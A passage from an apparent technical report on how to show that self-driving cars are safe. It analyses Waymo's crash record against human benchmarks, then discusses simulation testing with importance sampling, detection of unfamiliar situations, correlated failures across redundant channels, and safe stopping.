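The saving depends on justifying that 90%, a strong claim for a goal so far beyond human performance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system, verifiable by conventional means, that stops the car safely. But a backup can only stop the car for dangers it detects, and stopping is not always safe.

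The method is also very sensitive to failures. After one death, the full formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The paper assumes that no car's death rate can be below one in 10^15 miles, because of hardware faults such as a burst tyre. The least favourable prior places all the probability that the car is good at that limit, where even one death would be almost impossible, so a single death counts heavily against the car.

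### Waymo's crashes over 271.3 million miles

Waymo's record includes crashes, so any bound on its crash rates has to account for them. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. For a count of three, the standard 95% limits on the underlying average are 0.62 and 8.77, which put Waymo's rate between about 1% and 15% of the human rate. The table gives the same calculation for more common outcomes, using counts derived from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

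| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Chance variation in the human data is negligible because the benchmark covers billions of miles, but a badly chosen benchmark could still be wrong by much more than the width of the intervals.

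The count of three may also rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it and marks cases without a report as "unknown". According to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (Hawkins, 2026), Waymo claimed 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers through December 2025, which also works out at about three crashes. The confirmed count therefore did not rise over the 100 million miles since the earlier count, in which human drivers would have had about 21 serious crashes. If Waymo's rate had stayed the same, there would have been about a 17% chance of no new confirmed serious crashes over that distance, so luck could explain this.

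Missing police reports are another problem. In June 2026, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report to the regulator. Waymo's figures imply only one confirmed serious crash in the Phoenix area, which includes Scottsdale, presumably a death in 2025, so they appear to leave out the Scottsdale crash. Adding it would bring the total to four and the reduction to 93%, with an interval of 82% to 98%.

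### Deaths

If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo over the 271.3 million miles, the failure-free bound would be

3.0 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles

This is almost exactly the human rate that RAND used, so even a perfect record would only just have matched it.

The record includes at least two fatal crashes involving empty Waymos. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of one that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the rider and drove off, and the rider died, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists the other crash, in San Francisco in January 2025. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths and has three confirmed crashes, so at most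 one more crash could have been fatal, apart from cases still marked "unknown".

Nothing in the account of the Tempe crash suggests that the Waymo caused it. The crash still belongs in the comparison because the human benchmark also counts every vehicle in a crash, regardless of fault.

That benchmark should be local. A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provides the data for one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. At that rate, about 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

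| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With two fatal crashes, the bound is slightly above the human rate of 2.2. The record suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it does not quite show this with 95% confidence. Waymo says it does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

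### Disputes over the human benchmark

The IIHS study is the best independent check of the overall comparison. Automated-vehicle companies must report minor collisions that human drivers normally would not, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For 2021 to 2024, they found 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

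Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, although only two Waymo crashes in Austin met the test.

In San Francisco, the comparison also depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but the IIHS estimate by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS estimate only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, which tend to be busy and crash-prone, whereas the IIHS averages over the whole urban area.

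Weighting by location seems fairer, since a car that drives mostly downtown should not be judged against a suburban crash rate. But the choice of method has a large effect, as Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark and only about 64% below the corrected IIHS figure.

Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from several companies. Someone was hurt in 44% of driverless crashes when the automated car had a passenger, but in only 14% when it was empty. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often crashes cause injuries between automated and human-driven vehicles.

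Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The airbag comparison is a good answer because it shows the same 82% reduction without correcting for unreported crashes. If Waymo's empty cars had caused injuries as often as its occupied ones, it would have had about 284 injury crashes instead of 182, by a rough calculation from Jang's percentages. That total would still be 72% below the benchmark.

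Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than the human average does not make a fleet "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that these are the drivers on the road today, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a local crash rate for sober ones. It points instead to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which compared its cars with recent models driven by people. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, a figure based on only two claims against Waymo.

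Some critics look instead at city totals, which are too coarse to show whether Waymo's cars prevent injuries. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and that deaths went from 26 to 27. Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in the city in 2024. At its own published rates, that would have prevented about 80 injury crashes, including ones not reported to the police. Even if every trip replaced a human-driven one, the effect would be less than 3% of the city's injuries, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide.

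Some robotaxi rides add traffic instead of replacing a human-driven trip, because the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus or not travelled. At Waymo's reported rates, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased overall. This seems unlikely, although the figure depends on the benchmark.

Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. A crash count misses some harm, such as delays to ambulances. It also leaves out crashes that a Waymo may have helped cause without touching anyone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive round a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes this crash if nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo excludes such crashes because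 police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. The same rule applies to Waymo and human drivers, but it could still favour Waymo if its cars provoke such manoeuvres more often.

Waymo has sometimes claimed more than its data support. In October, Waymo (2026) called the evidence "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the estimated difference in crashes. "At least" is justified only in the sense that one crash can hurt several people, and it does not account for the uncertainty in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 510.

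### New software, cities and roads

Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software. The company says it does this because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, and because most of the miles are recent. Both points are true, but passengers ride in cars running the current version, which could be better or worse than the average of its predecessors.

By the failure-free bound, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's fleet drove that far in less than a month in early 2026. For fatal crashes, with a human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, the new version would need about 136 million miles, or roughly eight months at that pace. Waymo could therefore check serious injuries for each major release if it kept the software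 stable for a month, but it would usually update the software long before it had driven enough to learn much about deaths.

Evidence about an old version can count towards a new one if engineers have good reason to think the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues extend their 69-million-mile example to this case. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it must drive another 19 million miles without a death. If they are only 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the old version started with 90% confidence that it met its engineering goal, while the only prior evidence for the new one is the engineers' comparison.

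The same calculation applies to a new city. Waymo's published comparison covers only five of the areas where it operates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) studied how an insurer should combine a city's own crash record with the average for other cities. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, it found that each city's own record should get between 12% and 46% of the weight. Combining the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately, so experience in one place carries over to some extent. Four cities are too few to show how well it carries over to a place with snow or very different streets.

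Freeways are a larger gap, because Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo does not make clear whether its published total includes freeway miles, but a modest number would hardly change the overall result. If they made up 10% of the total, excluding them would lower the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 52. Even if all three actual crashes stayed in the count, the reduction would still be about 94%.

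That calculation does not measure how safe the cars are on freeways. Ten million freeway miles without a death would give an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is far too high to be useful. Waymo suspended its freeway driving in November 2026, and the surface-street record could not have shown whether that driving was safe.

### Faults that strike many cars at once

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. A faulty update, or a power cut that the software handles badly, could cause many crashes on one day after years without any.

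Suppose a shared fault affects the fleet once per 500 million miles on average and causes 100 serious-injury crashes when it does. Over the long run it would add 0.2 such crashes per million miles, almost as many as human drivers have in total. The chance of not seeing it in 271.3 million miles is

e^(−271.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 58%

Waymo's record could therefore be just as good even if such a fault existed, and the interval of 85% to 99% does not account for this.

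*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how severely dependence between tests can weaken the evidence they provide, using the example of a nuclear safety system that must respond correctly each time it is needed. Suppose the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand. If failures are independent, it has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. In the most extreme case the model allows, every test has the same result as the first. The system then has a 99.9% chance of passing all 3,000, so passing them gives almost no information about its failure rate.

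Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, and engineers cannot tell where from a crash record with no large cluster. More driving is a slow way to find out, because Waymo's fleet would need about 1.5 billion miles to have a 95% chance of encountering the imaginary fault even once, and that encounter would injure people. Releasing each update to a small part of the fleet first would limit the damage from a bad update, but a power cut would still affect every car in the area. Engineers can learn about that danger sooner by creating the conditions on a track or in simulation.

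## Testing rare situations deliberately

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate in a simulator is to run ordinary traffic at random and count the failures. This is very wasteful when failures are rare, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the runs contain. By the same square-root rule as for road deaths, a standard error (the typical chance error) of 10% takes about 100 failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, the tester needs about

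100 ÷ *p* runs

For a failure that happens once in a million runs, this comes to 100 million runs, and in nearly all of them the car drives without incident.

Engineers can see failures much sooner by making hard situations more common in a simulator or on a test track. Because this produces far more failures than driving on real streets would, they have to correct for the difference before they can estimate the real failure rate.

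### Importance sampling

The standard correction is called importance sampling:

1. Find out how often each kind of case occurs in real traffic.
2. Choose different frequencies for the test, with more of the hard cases.
3. Give each run a weight, which is the real frequency of its case divided by the test frequency.
4. Add up the weights of the runs that failed, and divide by the total number of runs.

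Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is very tight, and the car crashes in one tight cut-in out of 100 but never in the others. Its true chance of crashing in a cut-in is then one in a million. A tester who suspects that tight cut-ins matter runs 20,000 simulations and makes half of them tight. On average, the result is:

| | Tight cut-ins | Other cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cut-ins | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
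| Share of test runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each run | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 0 |

(100 × 0.0002) ÷ 20,000 = 1 in a million

The estimate has a standard error of about 10% and took 20,000 runs instead of 100 million. Without the weights, the tester would have reported a crash rate of 0.5%, which is 5,000 times too high.

The 10,000 ordinary runs produced no failures here, but DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends always including some ordinary runs. If the tester has guessed wrong about where the failures are, weighting the results cannot correct for cases that the test never includes.

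Even a mixed test can give a misleading estimate. Suppose an unknown bug also makes the car crash in one ordinary cut-in per million, so the true rate is two in a million. The test's 10,000 ordinary runs have a 99% chance of missing the bug, which would leave the estimate at about one in a million. In the other 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats is correct, but almost any single estimate here would be wrong.

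Testers therefore need a good way to find the failures first. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the research behind DNV's article, fits a statistical model to early results and uses it to choose new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe cases. In one example, in which one car followed another, the failures lay in a small region at the edge of the conditions that a simplified model had marked as safe. Halving the error took about four times as many tests with plain random sampling and about twice as many with the targeted method.

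### From a scenario to a concrete test

In scenario-based testing, engineers start with an abstract scenario, such as "a vehicle cuts in ahead". They choose its parameters, such as the gap and the closing speed, and take realistic ranges from recorded driving. A concrete test sets a value for each parameter, for example 12 metres and 5 metres per second. Testing every combination of 20 values per parameter takes 400 tests with two parameters and 64 million with six.

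The scenarios can come from the triggering conditions in a hazard analysis, or from driving logs. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank recorded scenes by risk. Given one hazardous scene and one ordinary scene, it ranked the hazardous one higher about 79% of the time. The ranking is useful for choosing what to test, but engineers who relied on it alone would miss many hazards.

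Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a driving test for automated cars. For situations where another vehicle cuts in, they calculate how hard the automated car must brake and compare this with human braking in recorded cut-ins. They leave out trivial cases and those that require harder braking than any recorded driver managed, then sample the remaining hard cases most densely.

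*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, in 14 simulated scenarios. The cut-in scenario had 36 cases based on 11,701 recorded cut-ins. The simulator ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failing the whole scenario. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It never hit a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but it had a collision in about 79% of runs where someone crossed elsewhere.

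Liu and colleagues assign 95% confidence to a pass. The calculation assumes that a car that passes one test case will probably pass similar ones. A bug in Autoware shows how this assumption can fail. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the car sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so fixed test cases could easily have missed it. The researchers found the bug by simulating whole trips, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

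### Performance in each situation

Engineers can combine the results of separate tests into one rate if they know how often each situation occurs:

overall failure rate = sum over all situations of (frequency × failure rate in that situation)

A single score for a whole test set can hide the situations that matter. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on driving images that contained 24,650 people, and it found 65% of them. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. If 10% of a fleet's encounters with pedestrians happened in such fog, the overall figure would fall to about 61%. (These are results for single images. A car sees many images of each person, so missing someone in one image need not cause a crash.)

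With only 22 people, the true share in fog could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, and the range is wider if several of them appeared in the same picture. Herd and colleagues therefore keep a separate estimate for each situation and record its uncertainty. Their combined estimate for people had the same average as the single score but, by their measure, about 21 times the uncertainty. The wide range for fog is a reason for engineers to stage more tests in it, or to keep the car out of it until they have.

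### Searching for failures

Testers can use a program to search for bugs. In the simplest version, the program scores each run by how close the car came to a collision, changes the parameters to try to bring it closer on the next run, and repeats. This is useful partly because people are poor at guessing which situations a system will handle badly. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's camera-noise tests, for example, complicated scenes such as junctions were not the most sensitive to noise.

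Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest the self-driving car and rewarded it for each crash (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). In one resulting crash, three vehicles boxed the car in.

Generated crashes can be unrealistic because the drivers in them cooperate in ways that real drivers almost never do. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that drivers in real crashes often notice the danger and try to avoid it, a stage that simulated crashes often leave out. If a car fails only when other drivers never brake, the failure may not need fixing.

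Varied scenarios aren't necessarily useful either. *SPHINX* (2026) argues that generated scenarios should target the weaknesses of the particular driving system under test. But the better a search does this, the less its crash count reflects how often the system would crash on real streets. If a search finds 400 crashes in 1,000 runs, they could all be versions of one bug that would appear once in a billion miles. To calculate a real-world crash rate, the tester needs to know how likely the search was to choose each case and how likely that case is in real traffic. Many search programs move towards the worst case they can find and don't provide these probabilities.

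Developers can use one method to find failures and another to estimate their rate. Kelly Smith writes in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* that the self-driving truck company Kodiak does both. Its BreakPoint tool adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving system and searches for combinations that cause a collision. A separate risk model then combines how often a scenario occurs, how likely it is to cause a collision, and how severe the collision would be. Kodiak says BreakPoint took minutes to find that the system misjudged the speed of stalled vehicles, an error that would have taken tens of thousands of miles on the road to appear. The company's article gives no collision rates, so outsiders cannot check the risk model.

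### The curse of rarity

Estimating a rate for a whole drive is harder than for a single cut-in, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of every decision that other drivers make. Suppose a test raises the frequency of a manoeuvre from 10% to 50% at each of 20 decisions. The weight of a run can then range from about one in 100 trillion to about 127,000, so a few runs dominate the average.

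Machine learning could help choose the right manoeuvres, but it has trouble with rare events. Liu and Feng (2022) name this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. If only one training example in a million contains useful information, the others add noise that can increase the variance of the learning signal at least a millionfold. Liu and Feng add that training on crashes alone is not enough, because the program also needs near misses to learn what prevents a crash.

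Feng and colleagues addressed both problems in their 2023 study. They deleted the moments in the training data when no crash was close, which removed 99.78% of the time steps in their basic experiment. Simulated vehicles behaved naturally most of the time, and the network changed the behaviour of only selected vehicles at selected moments, so most of the factors in each weight were exactly 1.

In that experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. The raw crash rate was 3.21 per 1,000 tests, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the experiment's precision. The new method needed about 91,000 tests to reach a set precision, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic, making it about 2,100 times faster. For 25-kilometre trips, it was about 940 times faster.

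Feng and colleagues also put a real car running Autoware on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. By their calculation, ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. All these speed-ups were measured by comparing two ways of sampling the same model of traffic, so they do not show whether the model matches real traffic.

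In 2026, Liu and colleagues extended this approach to a simulated town with roundabouts and traffic lights. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Autoware is a research platform and may well be worse than commercial systems, so this figure is little evidence about robotaxis. But the tests show that the method can expose a very unsafe system without putting anyone at risk. During the laps, Autoware also stopped in a junction for a vehicle facing a red light because its prediction software ignored traffic lights, a limitation already listed in its manual.

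### Scenes from learned world models

Traditional simulators need people to build the roads, objects and sensor models. A world model is a neural network that learns from video to generate what the sensors would record next. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a test in which the driving software plans a movement from generated images, and the world model then generates the view after that movement. This cycle repeats four times a second for seven cameras.

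Developers report using such models in their testing. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026) describes feeding generated scenes to Xiaomi's driving software. In *The Waymo World Model* (2026), Waymo says its model generates both camera and lidar data and can create a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. Engineers can also change a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Waymo does not say there how often the generated scenes match reality, or how it estimates the frequency of something its fleet has never encountered.

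If a car fails when it meets a generated elephant, the elephant may not be the cause. A tester can check this by running the same scene without the elephant. *Fail2Drive* (2026) similarly pairs each unfamiliar scenario in a traditional simulator with a familiar one that has the same location and traffic.

The tester can at least bound how often elephants appear. If a fleet has driven 300 million miles without meeting one, the failure-free bound puts such encounters below one per 100 million miles. If the car fails in a tenth of simulated encounters, elephants should cause less than one failure per billion miles. However, if 1,000 kinds of unseen event each have that same bound, their combined bound is one failure per million miles, which is too loose to be much use.

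### Situations the generator cannot produce

Weights cannot correct for situations that the generator never produces. Feng and colleagues varied the roads and the moving vehicles, but not the weather or temporary changes such as roadworks. In their 2026 crash-rate tests, Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of sensor data, so the tests could not include crashes caused by the cameras missing a pedestrian.

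Developers can estimate the size of this gap by collecting surprises that happened after they finished the generator and trying to recreate each one. Suppose a fleet meets a surprise every 100,000 miles, and the generator cannot recreate 30 out of 200. The fleet then meets a situation outside the simulation about every 667,000 miles. If it fails in a tenth of these, it has one such failure every 6.7 million miles. If the simulation predicted one failure per 10 million miles, it would have missed more than half of all failures. The 30 cases also show what to add to the generator. Developers will still miss some gaps, because the log doesn't contain the kinds of surprise that the Good-Turing estimate is meant to account for.

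### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can create false confidence by missing real failures, or false alarms by producing failures that would not happen on a road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle physics and safety outcomes. More realistic images are therefore weak evidence that a simulated pass or failure would also happen on the road.

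The errors may be largest in rare situations, where there is little real data to correct them. When Chen and colleagues simulated traffic with drivers whose behaviour varied along a bell curve, the simulated crash rate was much too low. A model with a heavier tail gave a rate close to the real one. The same error would spoil importance sampling, because it would give dangerous manoeuvres much too little weight.

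Matching the overall crash rate is a weak check on a simulator if its builders used crash data to tune it. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues say this confirms the simulator's fidelity. But the method in Part I adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes resemble real ones, so the close match may show only that the tuning worked.

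A better check is to replay real incidents that the simulator's builders have never seen. Someone outside the team should keep these incidents and withhold whole kinds of them, because a tenth recording of a flooded street tests little if the builders already have nine. The simulator should run the same software version that was in the car. Small differences can change how an encounter ends, so it should run each incident many times with slight variations, and the real outcome should be among the common ones. The set also needs ordinary encounters, because a simulator that made every drive end in a crash would pass a test containing only crashes.

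Some recent work includes parts of this check. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares the reactions of simulated vehicles with recordings that were not in their training data. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) replayed 90 recorded events in a world model, and the human driver's path succeeded in all of them. It also gave a driving system real images and generated versions of the same scenes, and the system made the same choice to stop or go 99% of the time. These results are good for scenes close to the recordings, but they provide little evidence about rare events such as tornadoes.

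Real incidents are also scarce. If a simulator reproduced 18 out of 20 withheld incidents, the true share of incidents it can reproduce could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

Track tests provide further evidence because the car, its sensors and its brakes are real. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla with a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten tests. Even if the tests had been a random sample of such encounters, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

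The most dangerous conditions are hard to check even on a track. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulator with a real car in extreme manoeuvres. The comparison showed that sideways acceleration in the simulator peaked at 3.5 to 11 times the real value, while the simulated car's body rolled only about a tenth as far as the real one's. For safety, the researchers ran the real car only where the simulator predicted that it would stay well within its physical limits, so they did not test the conditions most likely to make the car roll over.

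## Handling unfamiliar situations during operation

When a car encounters a situation that its tests didn't cover, it must detect that the situation is unfamiliar, reduce the danger, stop somewhere safe or get help, and resume once the problem is resolved. Detection may be the hardest step, because a network can give high-confidence outputs for inputs unlike its training data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

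Suppose a street is under deep water, and the training data contains only dry and wet roads. A distance check might catch this by comparing the camera image with the training data. Two pictures of the same street can differ in every pixel, so engineers compare the numbers that the network calculates internally as a summary of each image. For a single number, the check is

distance = difference from the training average ÷ usual spread in the training data

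A large distance raises an alarm. But a network that never had to tell deep water from a wet road in training may give both nearly the same summary, and the distance is then too small to raise the alarm.

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data, starting from different random values, and check whether their outputs disagree. The networks usually agree on familiar images because they all learned the same answer from the data. On the flooded street, one might output "road" and another "sky". This check can't detect a mistake that all the networks make.

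A check on the operational design domain compares current conditions with the written limits, using a rain sensor, wheel-slip measurements or a weather report. It's simple and easy to verify, but it covers only the conditions someone listed.

Finally, the car can check whether its sensors are consistent with each other. Still water may reflect lidar pulses away, leaving a hole in the lidar data where the camera shows a smooth road. Harmless things also cause mismatches. For example, lidar may register steam from a manhole as a solid object while radar detects nothing.

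All these checks may miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar things, such as the road worker holding a stop sign.

Another approach is to watch for predictions that go wrong. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) monitors the gap between where the software expected other road users to go and where they went. One bad prediction means little, so the detector adds up evidence until it is clear that the errors have changed. Waiting longer makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. By a classic result in statistics, the shortest achievable delay, counted in observations, is roughly

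delay ≈ ln(average number of observations between false alarms) ÷ evidence per observation

Suppose the car makes ten observations a second and each provides 0.5 units of evidence. With one false alarm an hour, the detection delay is about 2.1 seconds. With one every 100 hours, it is about 3.0 seconds, and a car at 35 mph travels another 14 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds. This is a fairly small increase in delay for 100 times fewer false alarms, but the method always reacts late because the surprising movement has to happen first.

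Prediction errors also vary in normal driving. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) models them as switching between modes, and rates driving datasets from easy to hard by how clearly the modes differ. A detector that ignored the modes could flag an ordinary change in traffic as something new.

On images of real roads, the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the choice of detector. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors on 100 images containing unfamiliar objects. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, a check for disagreement among several networks also flagged about 91% of the familiar ones, and a distance check flagged 87%. A network trained to be unsure about objects from an unrelated set of pictures flagged only 15%, and *RbA* (Nayal and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to about 5%.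 These figures are shares of pixels in single images, so they are not false-alarm rates per encounter. Commercial cars also have more sensors and far more training data.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of familiar encounters. In a million encounters, 100 are unfamiliar and 999,900 are familiar:

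true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

That is about 105 false alarms for each true one, and the detector still misses five unfamiliar situations.

Engineers can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, the score above which the detector sounds an alarm, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar encounters. The table shows this trade-off for the same detector, assuming that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar encounters follow two bell curves of equal width.

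| Familiar encounters that raise an alarm | False alarms per million encounters | Unfamiliar situations caught, out of 100 | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 99 | 505 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 81 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 60 | 1.7 |

Each step up the table adds more false alarms per extra catch than the step before: about 43 for the first step up from the bottom row, about 650 for the second, and about 10,000 for the third. Whether the extra catches justify the false alarms depends on what the car does when an alarm sounds. If it stops in the road, 10,000 needless stops could easily do more harm than one missed situation.

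The car can therefore respond in stages. A weak alarm might only slow it from 35 to 25 mph, which adds less than three seconds over 100 metres. With the braking figures from the earlier paddle example, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 49 to 26 metres. The car would request help or stop only if the alarm was strong or a weak one continued.

Combining alarms from many cars also helps when a surprise affects a whole area, but not when only one car meets it, as with a kangaroo on the road. Suppose 100 cars are in one district and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm each minute, which makes one false alarm a minute on average. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same minute is about one in ten million, so ten alarms almost certainly have a common cause.

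### Redundancy and shared failures

An obvious way to catch more is to add a second, separate channel, such as a lidar system that brakes for any solid object even if the camera network has missed it. If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million demands

If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both, joint failures happen about once in a million demands, 100 times as often as if the channels failed independently. A third channel vulnerable to the same cause would hardly help.

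Programs developed separately do not necessarily fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from a single specification for a missile-defence task, then ran each program on a million test inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

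One reason is that some inputs are harder for every channel. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, and each of two channels fails on 1% of the hard ones and never on the others. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 encounters. If their failures are independent within the hard encounters, both fail together once in a million encounters, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all encounters.

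Neural networks seem to have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared which images different networks and people got wrong. Networks with quite different designs made similar errors, while the networks' errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would produce. Newer networks may differ, but the result supports using a person as the second channel where there is time. It also suggests that two networks trained on similar images provide weak redundancy.

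Different kinds of sensors should share fewer failures, although heavy snow can affect cameras and lidar together. A gap in the requirements affects every channel based on them. By the failure-free bound, showing that the joint failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million demands without a joint failure.

### When stopping is dangerous

When a vehicle cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being stopped out of traffic. Aurora (2026), a self-driving truck company's reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, gives a typical example. If a truck requests remote help and gets no response, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

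Stopping removes the risk of the car driving into something, but it can create other dangers. A car stopped in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. One stopped on a railway crossing or in rising water is in more danger every minute. Stopping can also endanger people outside the car, such as the patients waiting for the blocked ambulances in Austin or the pedestrian dragged by a robotaxi that was pulling over.

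A stopped car is not always stable, either. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock that July ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours.

The right stopping place depends on the surroundings, which the car may already have misidentified. Engineers can reduce this problem by having the car choose the place in advance. It could keep track of the nearest spot it can reach without using the component in doubt, and avoid entering a junction, tunnel or rail crossing unless it detects room to leave.

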